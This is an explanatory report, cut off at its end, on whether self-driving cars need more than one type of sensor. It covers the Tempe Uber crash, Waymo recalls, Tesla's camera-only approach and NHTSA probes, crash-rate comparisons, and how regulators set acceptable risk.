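Engineers often judge a sensor disturbance by applying it to recorded data and counting the extra errors. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) tested how well this method predicts problems on the road. They applied 41 camera disturbances and 31 lidar disturbances, including noise, blur, fog and missing beams, to recordings. They then applied those the computer could process fast enough to live data in a Volkswagen Passat, which drove itself at 20 km/h along a public street with parked vehicles. The car used either a network that steers from camera images or a separate system based on lidar.

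Tests on recordings poorly predicted how the car would drive. On recordings, one method of thinning out the lidar points left only 74 percent of the usual detections, yet the car finished the route even at the strongest setting. Random spikes in the lidar data left 96 percent of detections, but the car failed at all three settings, twice by collision. With the camera system, simulated raindrops disturbed the steering commands on recordings eight times as much as one image filter did. The car completed the route with the raindrops at their strongest setting but crashed with the filter at its strongest.

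The lidar system detected at least 94 percent of nearby vehicles in the successful runs, but during the tests parked vehicles briefly disappeared from its detections between frames. Lambertenghi and colleagues think these gaps kept the planning software from settling on a path. Comparing two channels by the average share of objects each detects would miss these gaps.

Each of the two driving systems used only one type of sensor, so the experiment can't show how many failures a second sensor would have prevented. It probably would have prevented some, for example if a camera had kept detecting a parked car that the lidar lost. Lambertenghi and colleagues also improved the camera network's performance in real rain and glare without new hardware, by retraining it on disturbed images.

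### Shared labels and training data

Possenti and colleagues leave out mistakes made by the neural networks themselves, but these can also have a common cause. Two networks that use different sensors may still learn the same mistake if the same people labeled the training data for both.

Suppose annotators mark pedestrians in the lidar data and then copy the boxes into the camera images. A distant person in a dark coat who returned no lidar points gets no label. The lidar network never learns to find such people, and the camera network learns to classify them as empty road even when they are clearly visible. The test data have the same gap, so both networks still score well. A radar network trained on the same labels would not catch these people either. If 1 pedestrian in 10,000 is unlabeled and both networks learn to overlook such people, they miss 1 in 10,000 together, which is 25 times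 the joint miss rate of two independent networks that each miss 1 in 500.

Situations missing from the training data have the same effect. If one fleet collects the camera and lidar data on the same trips, a vehicle it never encountered, such as an overturned lorry, is missing from both training sets. Separate datasets reduce this overlap but, as in the image experiments described earlier, don't remove it. Using labels from a stronger network doesn't solve the problem by itself, because every channel trained on them can learn to miss the same objects as that network. People can usefully recheck objects that only one channel reports, since the labels may be wrong where they show no object.

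### Deliberate interference

Multiplying two channels' miss rates doesn't account for attackers, who choose situations in which both channels fail. Suppose two independent channels together miss 1 object in 250,000 in ordinary traffic, and somebody confronts the car with a deceptive object in 1 encounter out of 100,000. If the object fools both channels half the time, it adds 1 miss in 200,000, more than all the accidental misses. Nobody can estimate this added rate from test drives, because a channel that errs on one object in a million on the road might err nearly every time on an object made to deceive it.

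Tian and colleagues describe several published experiments. In one, researchers altered an object so that a driving system failed to detect it in synthesised camera and lidar data, and the car crashed. In another, researchers disturbed both sensors' data while keeping the two consistent. These experiments show that combining camera and lidar doesn't rule out such attacks, but they don't show how easily anyone could carry them out in traffic. An attack on lidar alone can also be dangerous if the car depends on it. In the motorway simulations, such an attack made the vehicle ahead disappear from the car's list of objects.

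Comparing sensors can expose an attack that changes the data of only one. Possenti and colleagues propose such comparisons for calibration faults, and an attack on one sensor would produce the same kind of disagreement. But the comparison doesn't show which sensor is wrong, and the car's rule for disagreements determines what an attacker can achieve. If the car reacts to an object that either of two channels reports, an attacker must fool both channels to hide an obstacle but only one to invent an obstacle. If the car reacts only when both channels report the object, inventing an obstacle is harder and hiding one is easier. With a two-of-three vote, the attacker must fool two channels to do either.

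If both sensors' data have changed in matching ways, comparing them won't reveal the change. The software can still check whether the scene makes sense over time. A car 15 metres ahead can't disappear between two frames, so the software can keep treating that space as occupied until a sensor shows it is clear. This causes some needless braking, and it fails if the software never detected the object.

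### Tempe: detected for more than five seconds

The table lists the main changes in how the software assessed the woman in the Tempe crash, based on the NTSB's record. For each moment, it also gives the constant deceleration that would have stopped the car before it reached her, calculated from the recorded speeds and ignoring the time the brakes need to take hold.

| Seconds before impact | Software's class | Software's prediction | Braking needed to stop (m/s²) |
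|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none | 1.8 |
| 5.2 | other (lidar) | stationary | 2.0 |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane | 2.7 |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | 4.0 |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane | 6.8 |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | 8.4 |

During the first two seconds, gentle braking would have been enough to stop. By the time the software recognised an emergency, stopping required harder braking than the 7 metres per second squared that Uber allowed.

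The second sensor may even have caused the car to lose information. The radar estimated the woman's speed when it first detected her. When the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object with no history and couldn't determine her speed. It never classified her as a pedestrian because it wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Because the software treated her as stationary, 1.5 seconds before impact it planned to steer around her on the right, the direction in which she was walking. That path was blocked 0.3 seconds later.

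A different algorithm would have helped most. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a test in which Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software, which kept an object's past positions when its class changed. According to Uber, this version recognised a pedestrian on a collision course 88 metres away and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact. From there, braking at about 2.5 metres per second squared would have stopped the car. The test shows that the sensors had collected enough data, but not how the new version would treat other pedestrians, because Uber ran the test itself and already knew which case the software had to handle.

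A different braking rule alone would have acted too late to prevent the collision, but it could have reduced the impact speed. Uber's software didn't brake hard when braking could only make a crash less severe. Removing its one-second pause before emergency braking, but keeping its limit on how quickly braking could build up, would have lowered the speed at which the car hit her only from 39 to about 35 miles per hour. After the crash, Uber removed the pause, allowed braking to build up four times as fast and let the car brake hard to reduce an impact. Under those rules, braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the speed to about 23 miles per hour. These speeds are also estimates from the recorded data.

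Uber told the investigators that removing the pause had not increased false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. The result is weak evidence about faster roads, where a false alarm does more harm.

The car had an independent second system, Volvo's emergency braking, but Uber had switched it off. In Volvo's simulation, the system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before impact, which in most variations gave the woman time to walk clear. The simulation assumed that the sensors would recognise her at 50 metres, about half a second before she appears in the car's video. The NTSB found that visibility at the scene was considerably better than in the video, so it remains uncertain how the real system would have performed on that road.

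Uber and Volvo gave two reasons for not running both systems at once. Their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. The redundant system could therefore have become a common cause of failure. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency, agreed with Volvo on when each system had priority, and left Volvo's braking on.

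### Waymo and the utility pole

On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car with no passengers hit a wooden utility pole in an alley in Phoenix while pulling over at low speed. Nobody was hurt. A manufacturer that recalls vehicles must send a notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) gives four conditions that had to coincide for such a collision:

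- the pole stood within the road's boundaries, and Waymo's map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface;
- the perception software gave the pole a low "damage score";
- the pole was in the car's intended path;
- no other object stood nearby that the car would have avoided anyway.

Waymo doesn't define the damage score in the notice. It presumably estimates how much harm hitting the object would do, which a car needs to know so that it doesn't stop for leaves or a plastic bag. The software must have detected something there to give the pole a score, so another sensor would have been unlikely to help unless it improved the score.

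A better scoring algorithm would have helped, and so would a more cautious rule. During a slow pull-over, stopping a metre short does almost no harm, so the car should avoid an object if there is even a small chance that it is solid, whatever its score. On a fast road the same rule would cause needless braking, so the threshold for ignoring an object should depend on the manoeuvre.

The map could have acted as a further safeguard, but it failed in the same place. Waymo fixed the software in all 672 affected cars between 29 May and 3 June and had them all on a corrected map by 6 June. Every car had the same software and therefore the same flaw, a common cause of failure across the whole fleet. Shared software also let Waymo fix them all within about two weeks of the collision.

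### Chains and gates

In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 cars because some had hit chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024 that NHTSA had asked about, and nine more between February and December 2024. Nobody was injured. Waymo attributes the collisions to how the software detected the barriers or responded to them, but doesn't say how many had each cause.

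A chain across a driveway may be hard for both lidar and cameras to detect. Lidar beams 0.2 degrees apart are 7 centimetres apart at 20 metres, so a level chain 2 centimetres thick can lie between them. In a camera image, the chain is a thin line against a busy background. A second lidar of the same kind would add some points, but the software would still have to recognise a barrier from very few points. If the software detects the chain but judges it harmless, more points might not help.

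Waymo solved most of the problem with software alone. It released the decisive version on 7 November 2024 and had it in every car by 26 December. The company says this version "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but doesn't claim that it eliminated them. The last collision on the list happened on 11 December, during the rollout, and the notice doesn't include the software version that car was running. A cautious braking rule would also have helped at low speed, where the car can stop for any line across its path and check again.

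### Water, closed roads and school buses

Later recalls concern how cars handle a scene more than whether they detect the objects in it. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars that had stopped for school buses moved off too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. The remedy changed a priority in the software, which had given too much weight to getting out of other vehicles' way. The software needed a different rule for when to start moving again. Another sensor or a better detector would not have helped, because the cars had already detected the buses and stopped.

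On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In its letter on the recall, which covers 3,791 vehicles, NHTSA (2026) describes software that may let the car slow down and then drive into standing water. Slowing suggests that the car had detected something. A map of road heights or a flood warning might have helped, because a camera or lidar can register the surface of muddy water without measuring its depth. Without such information, the safe rule is to stay out of water of unknown depth. Waymo changed its operations on the day of the incident, in effect narrowing the operational design domain, the conditions in which it lets the cars drive themselves.

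Failures at closed roads have been harder to fix. In June 2026, NHTSA (2026) acknowledged a recall of 3,871 vehicles that might enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some had driven past ramp-closure signs. Rivers's (2026) *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles twice on one day in November. One recall again concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

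Lidar and radar can locate a sign or a police officer, but they can't read the sign or easily interpret the officer's gestures. The car has to rely on its cameras and the software that interprets their images, so a different algorithm is the most likely remedy. In the freeway cases, a live feed of road closures would provide a second source of information that doesn't depend on the car recognising the sign. For a hand signal, the car can fall back on a rule that keeps it stopped until the officer clearly waves it on, though this would sometimes block traffic.

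## Can cameras alone be safe enough?

Cameras probably record enough information for a car to drive at least as well as a person in good visibility. But nobody has shown that a car with only cameras can reliably detect when glare, fog or dust has blinded them. The published crash figures are too few and too inconsistent to settle whether cameras alone are safe enough.

Among the main robotaxi operators, only Tesla relies on cameras alone. Its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software drives customers' cars while the person at the wheel supervises, and a modified version drives its robotaxis. NHTSA puts the robotaxi fleet at about 1,000 vehicles (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). Waymo, Amazon's Zoox and the Chinese operators Baidu and Pony.ai all combine cameras, lidar and radar. Pony.ai's seventh-generation cars, introduced in 2025, carry 14 cameras,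 nine lidar units and four radars.

Chinese carmakers are divided over lidar. Many of their electric cars now come with it as standard. When BYD extended driver assistance to most of its range in 2025, the expensive versions had lidar and the cheapest had cameras and radar. XPeng dropped lidar from its P7+, launched in 2024, but kept radar. All of these cars still need a driver who watches the road.

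### People drive by sight

Tesla mainly argues that people drive with their eyes, so cameras and a good enough neural network should be able to drive too. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, accepts the premise, and is quoted in TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can't support fully autonomous driving systems* calling human drivers a "proof of existence". But he objects that such a system could only roughly match a human driver, and he wants to do better.

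A camera-only car could be safer than a human driver without seeing any better, because people also crash when they are tired, drunk or looking at a phone. Tesla made this point in a post quoted in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter with questions about the company's public claims. Tesla wrote that a computer never gets sleepy. Its cameras also cover all directions at once.

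Human driving shows that images contain enough information for a human brain to drive, but not that a particular network can extract it. On the nuScenes dataset, camera-only detectors scored well below lidar-only ones, though a better network could narrow that gap.

Distance is a smaller problem for cameras than it first seems, because a car can judge when to brake without knowing how far away an object is. Suppose a car closes at 20 metres per second on a stopped vehicle 1.8 metres wide. With the 2,000-pixel focal length used earlier, the vehicle is 72 pixels wide in the image at 50 metres and 75 pixels wide a tenth of a second later, at 48 metres. The time left before impact is

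0.1 s × 72 / (75 − 72) = 2.4 s,

which is correct, and the calculation uses neither the distance nor the vehicle's true width. But an error of one pixel in the growth changes the answer to 1.8 or 3.6 seconds, so the software has to average over many frames. Radar measures the closing speed in a single frame, and lidar measures the distance. Both methods save time, which matters most when an object appears late.

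### Price and the size of the fleet

Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* reports that Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI software, argued to investors that cameras alone can make self-driving safe and affordable. Cheap sensors allow a large fleet, which records rare events. In a post that NHTSA quotes, Tesla says its cars together drive half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and concludes that FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, however rare.

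At that pace, the fleet covers about 200 million miles a day, so it would encounter a one-in-a-million-mile event about 200 times a day. This helps fill gaps in the training data, but it can't make up for poor images. If low sun has washed a pedestrian out of the image, training on a million more washed-out images won't make her visible. Humans also drive most of those miles, so the data shows what happens on the road but not how the software would have handled it.

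The price argument for using cameras alone has weakened as lidar has become cheaper. If extra sensors added $5,000 to the cost of a robotaxi that drives 250,000 miles, they would cost two cents a mile. Leaving them out matters more for a private car that covers 25,000 miles in its first two years, or for a carmaker with thin margins.

### Which sensor should the car believe?

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote in August 2025 that lidar and radar make a car less safe, because when they disagree with the cameras the car can't tell which is right. The standard reply is that the car can use both reports, weighing each by how often that sensor is wrong and how serious each mistake would be, and slow down while it collects more data. If the car's software has accurate error rates for its sensors, adding a second sensor can't make its expected performance worse, because the software can always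 ignore the new sensor.

Musk has a point about the condition on error rates. In the earlier pedestrian example, a camera reported a pedestrian and a lidar didn't. Because the lidar missed only 10 percent of pedestrians, the probability that she was there fell from 49 to 9 percent. If fog raises the lidar's miss rate to 60 percent but the software still assumes 10 percent, the true probability is 37 percent. With the costs used earlier, the car should brake hard, and a car with only the camera would have done so. The car with the lidar only slows gently, because its software still calculates a probability of 9 percent.

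Similarly, in tests of real detectors, a fused detector did worse with fogged camera images than with no images. Engineers can fix this by measuring each sensor's errors separately in each condition and by training the network to recognise bad data. Removing the second sensor also removes the disagreement, but the camera still makes mistakes, and the car loses a way to notice them.

Musk seems to think the problem is radar quality. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports that Tesla's engineers warned that rain and sun could blind the cameras, and that Musk overruled them. He later admitted privately that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone. He said no good enough radar was available at the time, but such radars are now common.

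### Driving no faster than the cameras can see

Waymo argues that lidar and radar compensate for cameras' weaknesses in darkness, glare and fog. Lidar is the better backup at night, and radar is better in fog. Dolgov also claims more broadly that using several sensor types provides more than a failsafe. The nuScenes comparison of camera and lidar partly supports him, because the lidar detector found about 42 percent of the objects that the camera detector missed.

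A camera-only car can also stay safe by slowing down until it can stop within the distance it can see, as human drivers are supposed to do. If it needs half a second to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared on a wet road, its stopping distance in metres at speed *v* is 0.5*v* + *v*²/10. With 50 metres of visibility, it can drive at up to 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. With 20 metres, it can drive at up to 43 km/h.

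Slowing down in poor visibility works only if the car correctly estimates how far its cameras can see. A car that estimates 100 metres will drive at 105 km/h. If the true distance is only 50 metres, it will hit a stopped vehicle at about 80 km/h. When lidar or radar detects a lorry 80 metres ahead and the camera shows only grey, the car can tell immediately that the camera is missing things. A camera-only car has to recognise from the images alone that they are poor, and fog can look like an empty road. Federal regulators are investigating whether Tesla's software can do this.

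### Tesla's crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024, after four reported crashes of cars using FSD in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian (ABC News, *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*). When NHTSA closed the first phase on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury.

The alleged defect is in the software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. Tesla introduced this software when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes the agency reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found more such crashes in Tesla's answers to its questions, and in each of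 those FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Radar detects moving vehicles ahead well, and glare and dust don't affect it much, so it might have prevented some of these crashes. But NHTSA doesn't say whether the vehicles ahead were moving. If they had stopped, a radar that discards echoes from stationary objects would have missed them too.

Tesla began work on an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. It also told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting, so there may have been more than nine. NHTSA also doesn't compare the number of crashes with the miles driven in poor visibility,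 so it's hard to tell how often such crashes happen.

The second phase, an Engineering Analysis, covers about 3.2 million vehicles and six more recent incidents, as NHTSA set out when it opened. It is the last step before the agency either closes a case or seeks a recall. In its letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA put 24 numbered requests to Tesla. Several of them would supply the evidence that the public dispute lacks:

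- everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of cameras alone;
- how far away the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare;
- how often the software that detects poor visibility is right, misses it or raises a false alarm, and at what threshold;
- what Tesla changed to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether this made the system miss more;
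- why in 2024 Tesla changed the warning from red to yellow and removed its chime.

The warning software is itself a detector with a threshold. If it is too sensitive, it hands control back on every sunny evening and drivers learn to ignore the warnings, but if it is too lenient, it lets the car keep driving when its cameras can't see. NHTSA also asks Tesla about Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", which he made in reply to a post saying that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

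Tesla says that photon counting, its method of reading the camera sensors directly, removes the effect of glare. NHTSA has asked for the tests behind this claim and a list of the cars that have the feature. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended Tesla's deadline from 12 August to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on photon counting and the radar document. At that point the investigation was still open and had not led to a recall.

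These crashes involved cars with a driver who was supposed to take over. A robotaxi has no driver to warn, so its software must slow down or stop by itself. But its operator can keep the fleet off the road in fog, which is harder for a company that sells cars to the public.

### Williston: a crash with camera and radar

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's earlier driver-assistance system, drove into the side of a lorry trailer that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida. The crash killed the driver, Joshua Brown. The car had both a camera and a radar, but it did not brake.

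According to Teslarati, Tesla said the camera didn't distinguish the trailer's white side from a brightly lit sky. Musk said at the time that the radar tunes out anything that looks like an overhead road sign, to avoid false braking. A trailer crossing at right angles gives the same Doppler reading as a sign or a bridge, and it stands high off the ground. The two sensors failed for different physical reasons, but one unusual scene caused both failures.

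The radar almost certainly received a strong echo, but the software was built to discard it. NHTSA closed its investigation in 2017 without finding a defect, reasoning that automatic braking of that period was meant for rear-end collisions, not crossing traffic. Lidar would probably have done better, because white paint reflects laser pulses well and lidar measures an object's height above the road.

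Teslarati also reported that NHTSA asked Tesla in 2016 how the car detects degraded input from its cameras and other sensors, and how it alerts the driver. Ten years later, the agency is asking almost the same question about cars without radar.

### What the crash rates can and can't show

Companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA, and several writers have divided these counts by the miles driven:

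| Service | Safety monitor in the car | Miles | Reported crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Austin, to February 2026 | mostly yes | about 800,000 | 14 | 18 |
| Tesla, driverless, to September 2026 | no | nearly 2 million | 24 | 12 |
| Waymo, to autumn 2025 | no | over 125 million | 1,267 | 10 |

The first row comes from Fortune (2026) and the third from Electrek. The second comes from *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), by a persistent critic of Tesla who works from NHTSA's reports. On these counts, Tesla's driverless cars crash about as often as Waymo's. With only 24 crashes, Tesla's true rate could be anywhere from 8 to 18 per million miles, a range that includes Waymo's rate of 10.

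A raw count also includes very different events. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of about 50 million Waymo miles found 1.28 crashes per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate in that study is an eighth of its raw figure, so the two can't cover the same kinds of crash.

**Supervision.** A safety monitor prevents some crashes, so Tesla's early figures probably make its software look safer than it is, and nobody outside the company knows by how much. The later figures are also hard to interpret because people sometimes drive the cars remotely. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote driver was operating a Tesla robotaxi, three of them since the cars went driverless in January 2026. These crashes weren't camera errors, but in four of the five, the car had already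 stopped or couldn't proceed by itself. None of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox describes a remote driver.

Tesla North's *Tesla Robotaxi Fleet Goes 4 Months Without an At-Fault FSD Crash* (2026) counts three minor incidents from February through the spring of 2026, and in each, another driver hit a stationary Tesla. Such crashes are weak evidence about perception. But Waymo's total also includes crashes that other drivers caused, so excluding them for only one company would distort the comparison.

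Most of Tesla's driverless miles are in Austin, but Waymo drives more in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Austin is also the exception to Waymo's good results in the insurance institute's study (Carscoops, *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin*, 2026). Comparing Tesla's record with Waymo's national average may therefore make Tesla look worse than it is.

Tesla drove 438,000 driverless miles in Austin in the week to 18 October 2026. Waymo averaged 406,000 a week there from April to June, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). Musk declared a win, although the figures come from different months and Waymo drove about seven times as far nationally. In December, Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles but didn't make clear whether this includes supervised driving (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million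 Autonomous Miles*). It probably does, because otherwise the fleet would have had to average about a million miles a week since mid-October, nearly twice its best week until then.

A comparison would be fairer if both services drove similar mileage in the same city. If one had 10 crashes per million miles and the other 20, each would need to drive about 2.4 million miles, or six weeks at the October pace, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 10 and 12, each would need to drive 43 million miles, which would take about two years.

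Tesla blacked out the descriptions in its crash reports at least until February 2026, while Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nuro published theirs, according to EVXL's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026). NHTSA began an audit of Tesla because numerous reports had arrived several months or more after the crashes (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). Tesla's own FSD safety data can also miss a crash severe enough to destroy the car's data connection, according to a letter from Senator Markey's office.

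The human benchmark is also uncertain. Fortune compares the 14 early crashes with the four predicted by Tesla's own figure for minor collisions and the 1.6 predicted by a government estimate of one crash every 500,000 miles. Tesla's cars appear to crash roughly four or eight times as often as human drivers, depending on the benchmark. EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) explains that the government estimate counts only crashes reported to the police, while robotaxi operators also report minor bumps.

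The same problem affects the best evidence in Tesla's favour. In its first robotaxi safety report, in October 2026, Tesla reported 3.1 million driverless miles with no injuries or airbag deployments, according to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a short automated news item. Tesla expected human drivers to cause nine injury crashes over that distance. If nine is right, a car no safer than a human would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of causing none. At the national injury rate used in RAND's calculation, the expected number is only about 2.4, and the chance of causing none rises to 9 percent. City streets have more injury crashes per mile than the national average, so Tesla's benchmark may be reasonable. The claim of no injuries is harder to accept, since Motorhead found a driverless crash in August or September after which someone needed hospital treatment, though Tesla may count injuries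 differently.

Even a perfect comparison of Waymo's and Tesla's services would not isolate the effect of the sensors, because the companies also differ in their maps, software, operating rules and years of testing. A direct test would compare the same driving software with and without lidar and radar, on the same roads and in the same weather, but no company has published one.

### Do regulators require a second type of sensor?

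Neither US federal rules nor UN Regulation 171, which governs driver assistance in Europe and many other countries, prescribes a set of sensors. When NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in 2024, the United States had no federal regulations specifically for autonomous vehicles, although such vehicles must meet the general safety rules. NHTSA doesn't allege in its case against the company that the cars lack radar. Either a working warning system or a radar could satisfy the agency.

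California allows Waymo and Zoox, but not Tesla, to sell driverless rides. EVXL reports that Waymo documented more than 13 million test miles in the state before receiving its commercial permit, while Tesla has logged 562 since 2016.

The Dutch vehicle authority has approved Tesla's camera-only driver assistance, so a supervised system can pass in Europe without a second type of sensor. But Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that the authority's file on the approval is closed to the public. Popa also describes two fatal US crashes in which Teslas with driver assistance engaged had stopped in live traffic lanes. Tesla blacked out the reasons in its reports, so outsiders can't tell whether the cars stopped because their cameras wrongly detected something.

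## What error rate justifies putting a vehicle on the road?

The share of wrong predictions cannot determine whether a vehicle should be on the road, because regulators, carmakers and their critics judge a car by the harm it does, and they disagree about what to compare that harm with. Harm per hour of driving is a more useful measure, but at the same rate, a large fleet will injure far more people than a small one.

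### How fleet size turns a rate into casualties

A robotaxi that drives 20 hours a day is on the road for 7,300 hours a year. Oboril and colleagues assume that a human driver has a severe accident about every 10⁵ hours, and they want automated cars to be 10 to 100 times better. For a whole fleet, these rates give the following numbers of serious failures, meaning collisions that severely injure or kill someone:

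| One serious failure every | One car | 1,000 cars | 100,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ hours (human drivers) | one in 14 years | 73 a year | 7,300 a year |
| 10⁶ hours | one in 137 years | 7 a year | 730 a year |
| 10⁷ hours | one in 1,370 years | 0.7 a year | 73 a year |

Even if autonomous vehicles were a hundred times safer than human drivers, a fleet of 100,000 would have 73 serious collisions a year, more than one a week. Human drivers would have 7,300 in the same hours of driving, but those drivers have little in common. The fleet's 73 collisions would all involve one company's software, and several might have the same cause.

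A fleet of 1,000 cars that averages one serious failure every 10⁷ vehicle-hours has a 48 percent chance of going a year without one. A year without a serious failure is strong evidence against a rate of one every 10⁶ hours, which would produce such a year only about 1 time in 1,500, but it does little to distinguish a rate of one every 10⁷ hours from one every 10⁸.

By the motorway formula described earlier, a car that meets the 10⁷-hour target can have at most one severe missed frame per 2 million hours, whatever its detector's overall error rate.

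### Fewer casualties than human drivers

In 2017 an ethics commission set up by Germany's transport ministry proposed a standard that the German car industry has largely adopted. Regulators should license automated driving only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving, which the commission called a positive balance of risks. If the balance is positive, they may accept the risk that technology can't remove (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*). The rule thus permits a car that is expected to kill people, as long as it kills fewer than human drivers would.

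The acceptable error rate depends on which human drivers the car must outperform. Goodall (2021) points out that national crash rates include drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that crashes at the average rate is "somewhere between drunk and sober". Suppose drunk drivers cover 3 percent of all miles but cause 30 percent of deaths. Sober drivers then cause 70 percent of deaths over 97 percent of the miles, so their death rate per mile is 0.72 times the average. A car that is 20 percent safer than average would still be about 11 percent more dangerous than a sober driver.

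Roads and vehicles matter as much. Koopman and Widen report that in Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest. The average American car is about 12 years old and lacks recent safety equipment. Koopman and Widen imagine a new automated car with a death rate 10 percent below average, entirely because it has automatic emergency braking. Its computer driver is worse than a person driving the same car, but the comparison with older cars hides this. They call this effect a risk subsidy.

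People disagree on how much safer than human drivers autonomous vehicles should be. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 survey in which people said they would tolerate cars four to five times as safe as a human driver, but would broadly accept only cars a hundred times as safe. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that even cars a hundred times as safe would kill about 30 people a year in Germany, where lightning kills about four.

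A lower casualty total can also hide a shift in who gets hurt. Goodall gives the example of a car that saves 1,000 occupants and kills 100 more pedestrians. A 2020 ethics report for the European Commission recommended that no category of road user should face a higher risk, even if total casualties fall. This test is much stricter, because a car must be at least as safe as human drivers for every group.

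### Deploying early because waiting costs lives

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, supports a more permissive rule. It compares 500 modeled futures. In one, cars that are 10 percent safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90 percent safer by 2035, and cover 80 percent of American miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators wait for nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040. Buyers trust these cars more, so the cars reach 80 percent of miles in 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

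*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report, found that introducing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives in the long term in every scenario it examined, and in the near term in most of them. Waymo cites this research to explain why it doesn't wait for perfect technology.

The estimated benefit of selling the cars early depends on an assumption about learning. Kalra and Groves expect cars to improve faster the more they are driven, so they assume that cars sold early will be nearly perfect by 2035, while cars held back will not reach that level until 2040. Developers also learn from supervised test cars, recordings and simulation. If these are enough to make the cars nearly perfect by 2035 without early sales, waiting would cause fewer deaths than estimated.

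A more serious objection is that nobody could tell when a car had become 10 percent safer. By the formula Kalra and Paddock used to calculate test distances for RAND, showing a 10 percent reduction in deaths takes 51 billion miles. Waymo would need about 250 years to drive that far at its rate of about 50 million miles a quarter. A regulator who adopted the rule would have to rely on data on less serious crashes or on the developer's own estimate. If the estimate was slightly too optimistic, the cars would cause extra deaths at first, and Koopman and Widen argue that today's road users would then bear a risk for the benefit of future ones.

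Public reaction can also cancel the gain. Kalra herself thinks the right threshold is probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because a backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry. In 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) describe that crash in *Rise of the machines* as enough to end Cruise's driverless programme.

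RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a self-driving company, during her research, and says this did not influence it. The model's arithmetic doesn't depend on her motives, but outsiders can't easily check its assumptions about how fast the cars improve.

### No unreasonable risk

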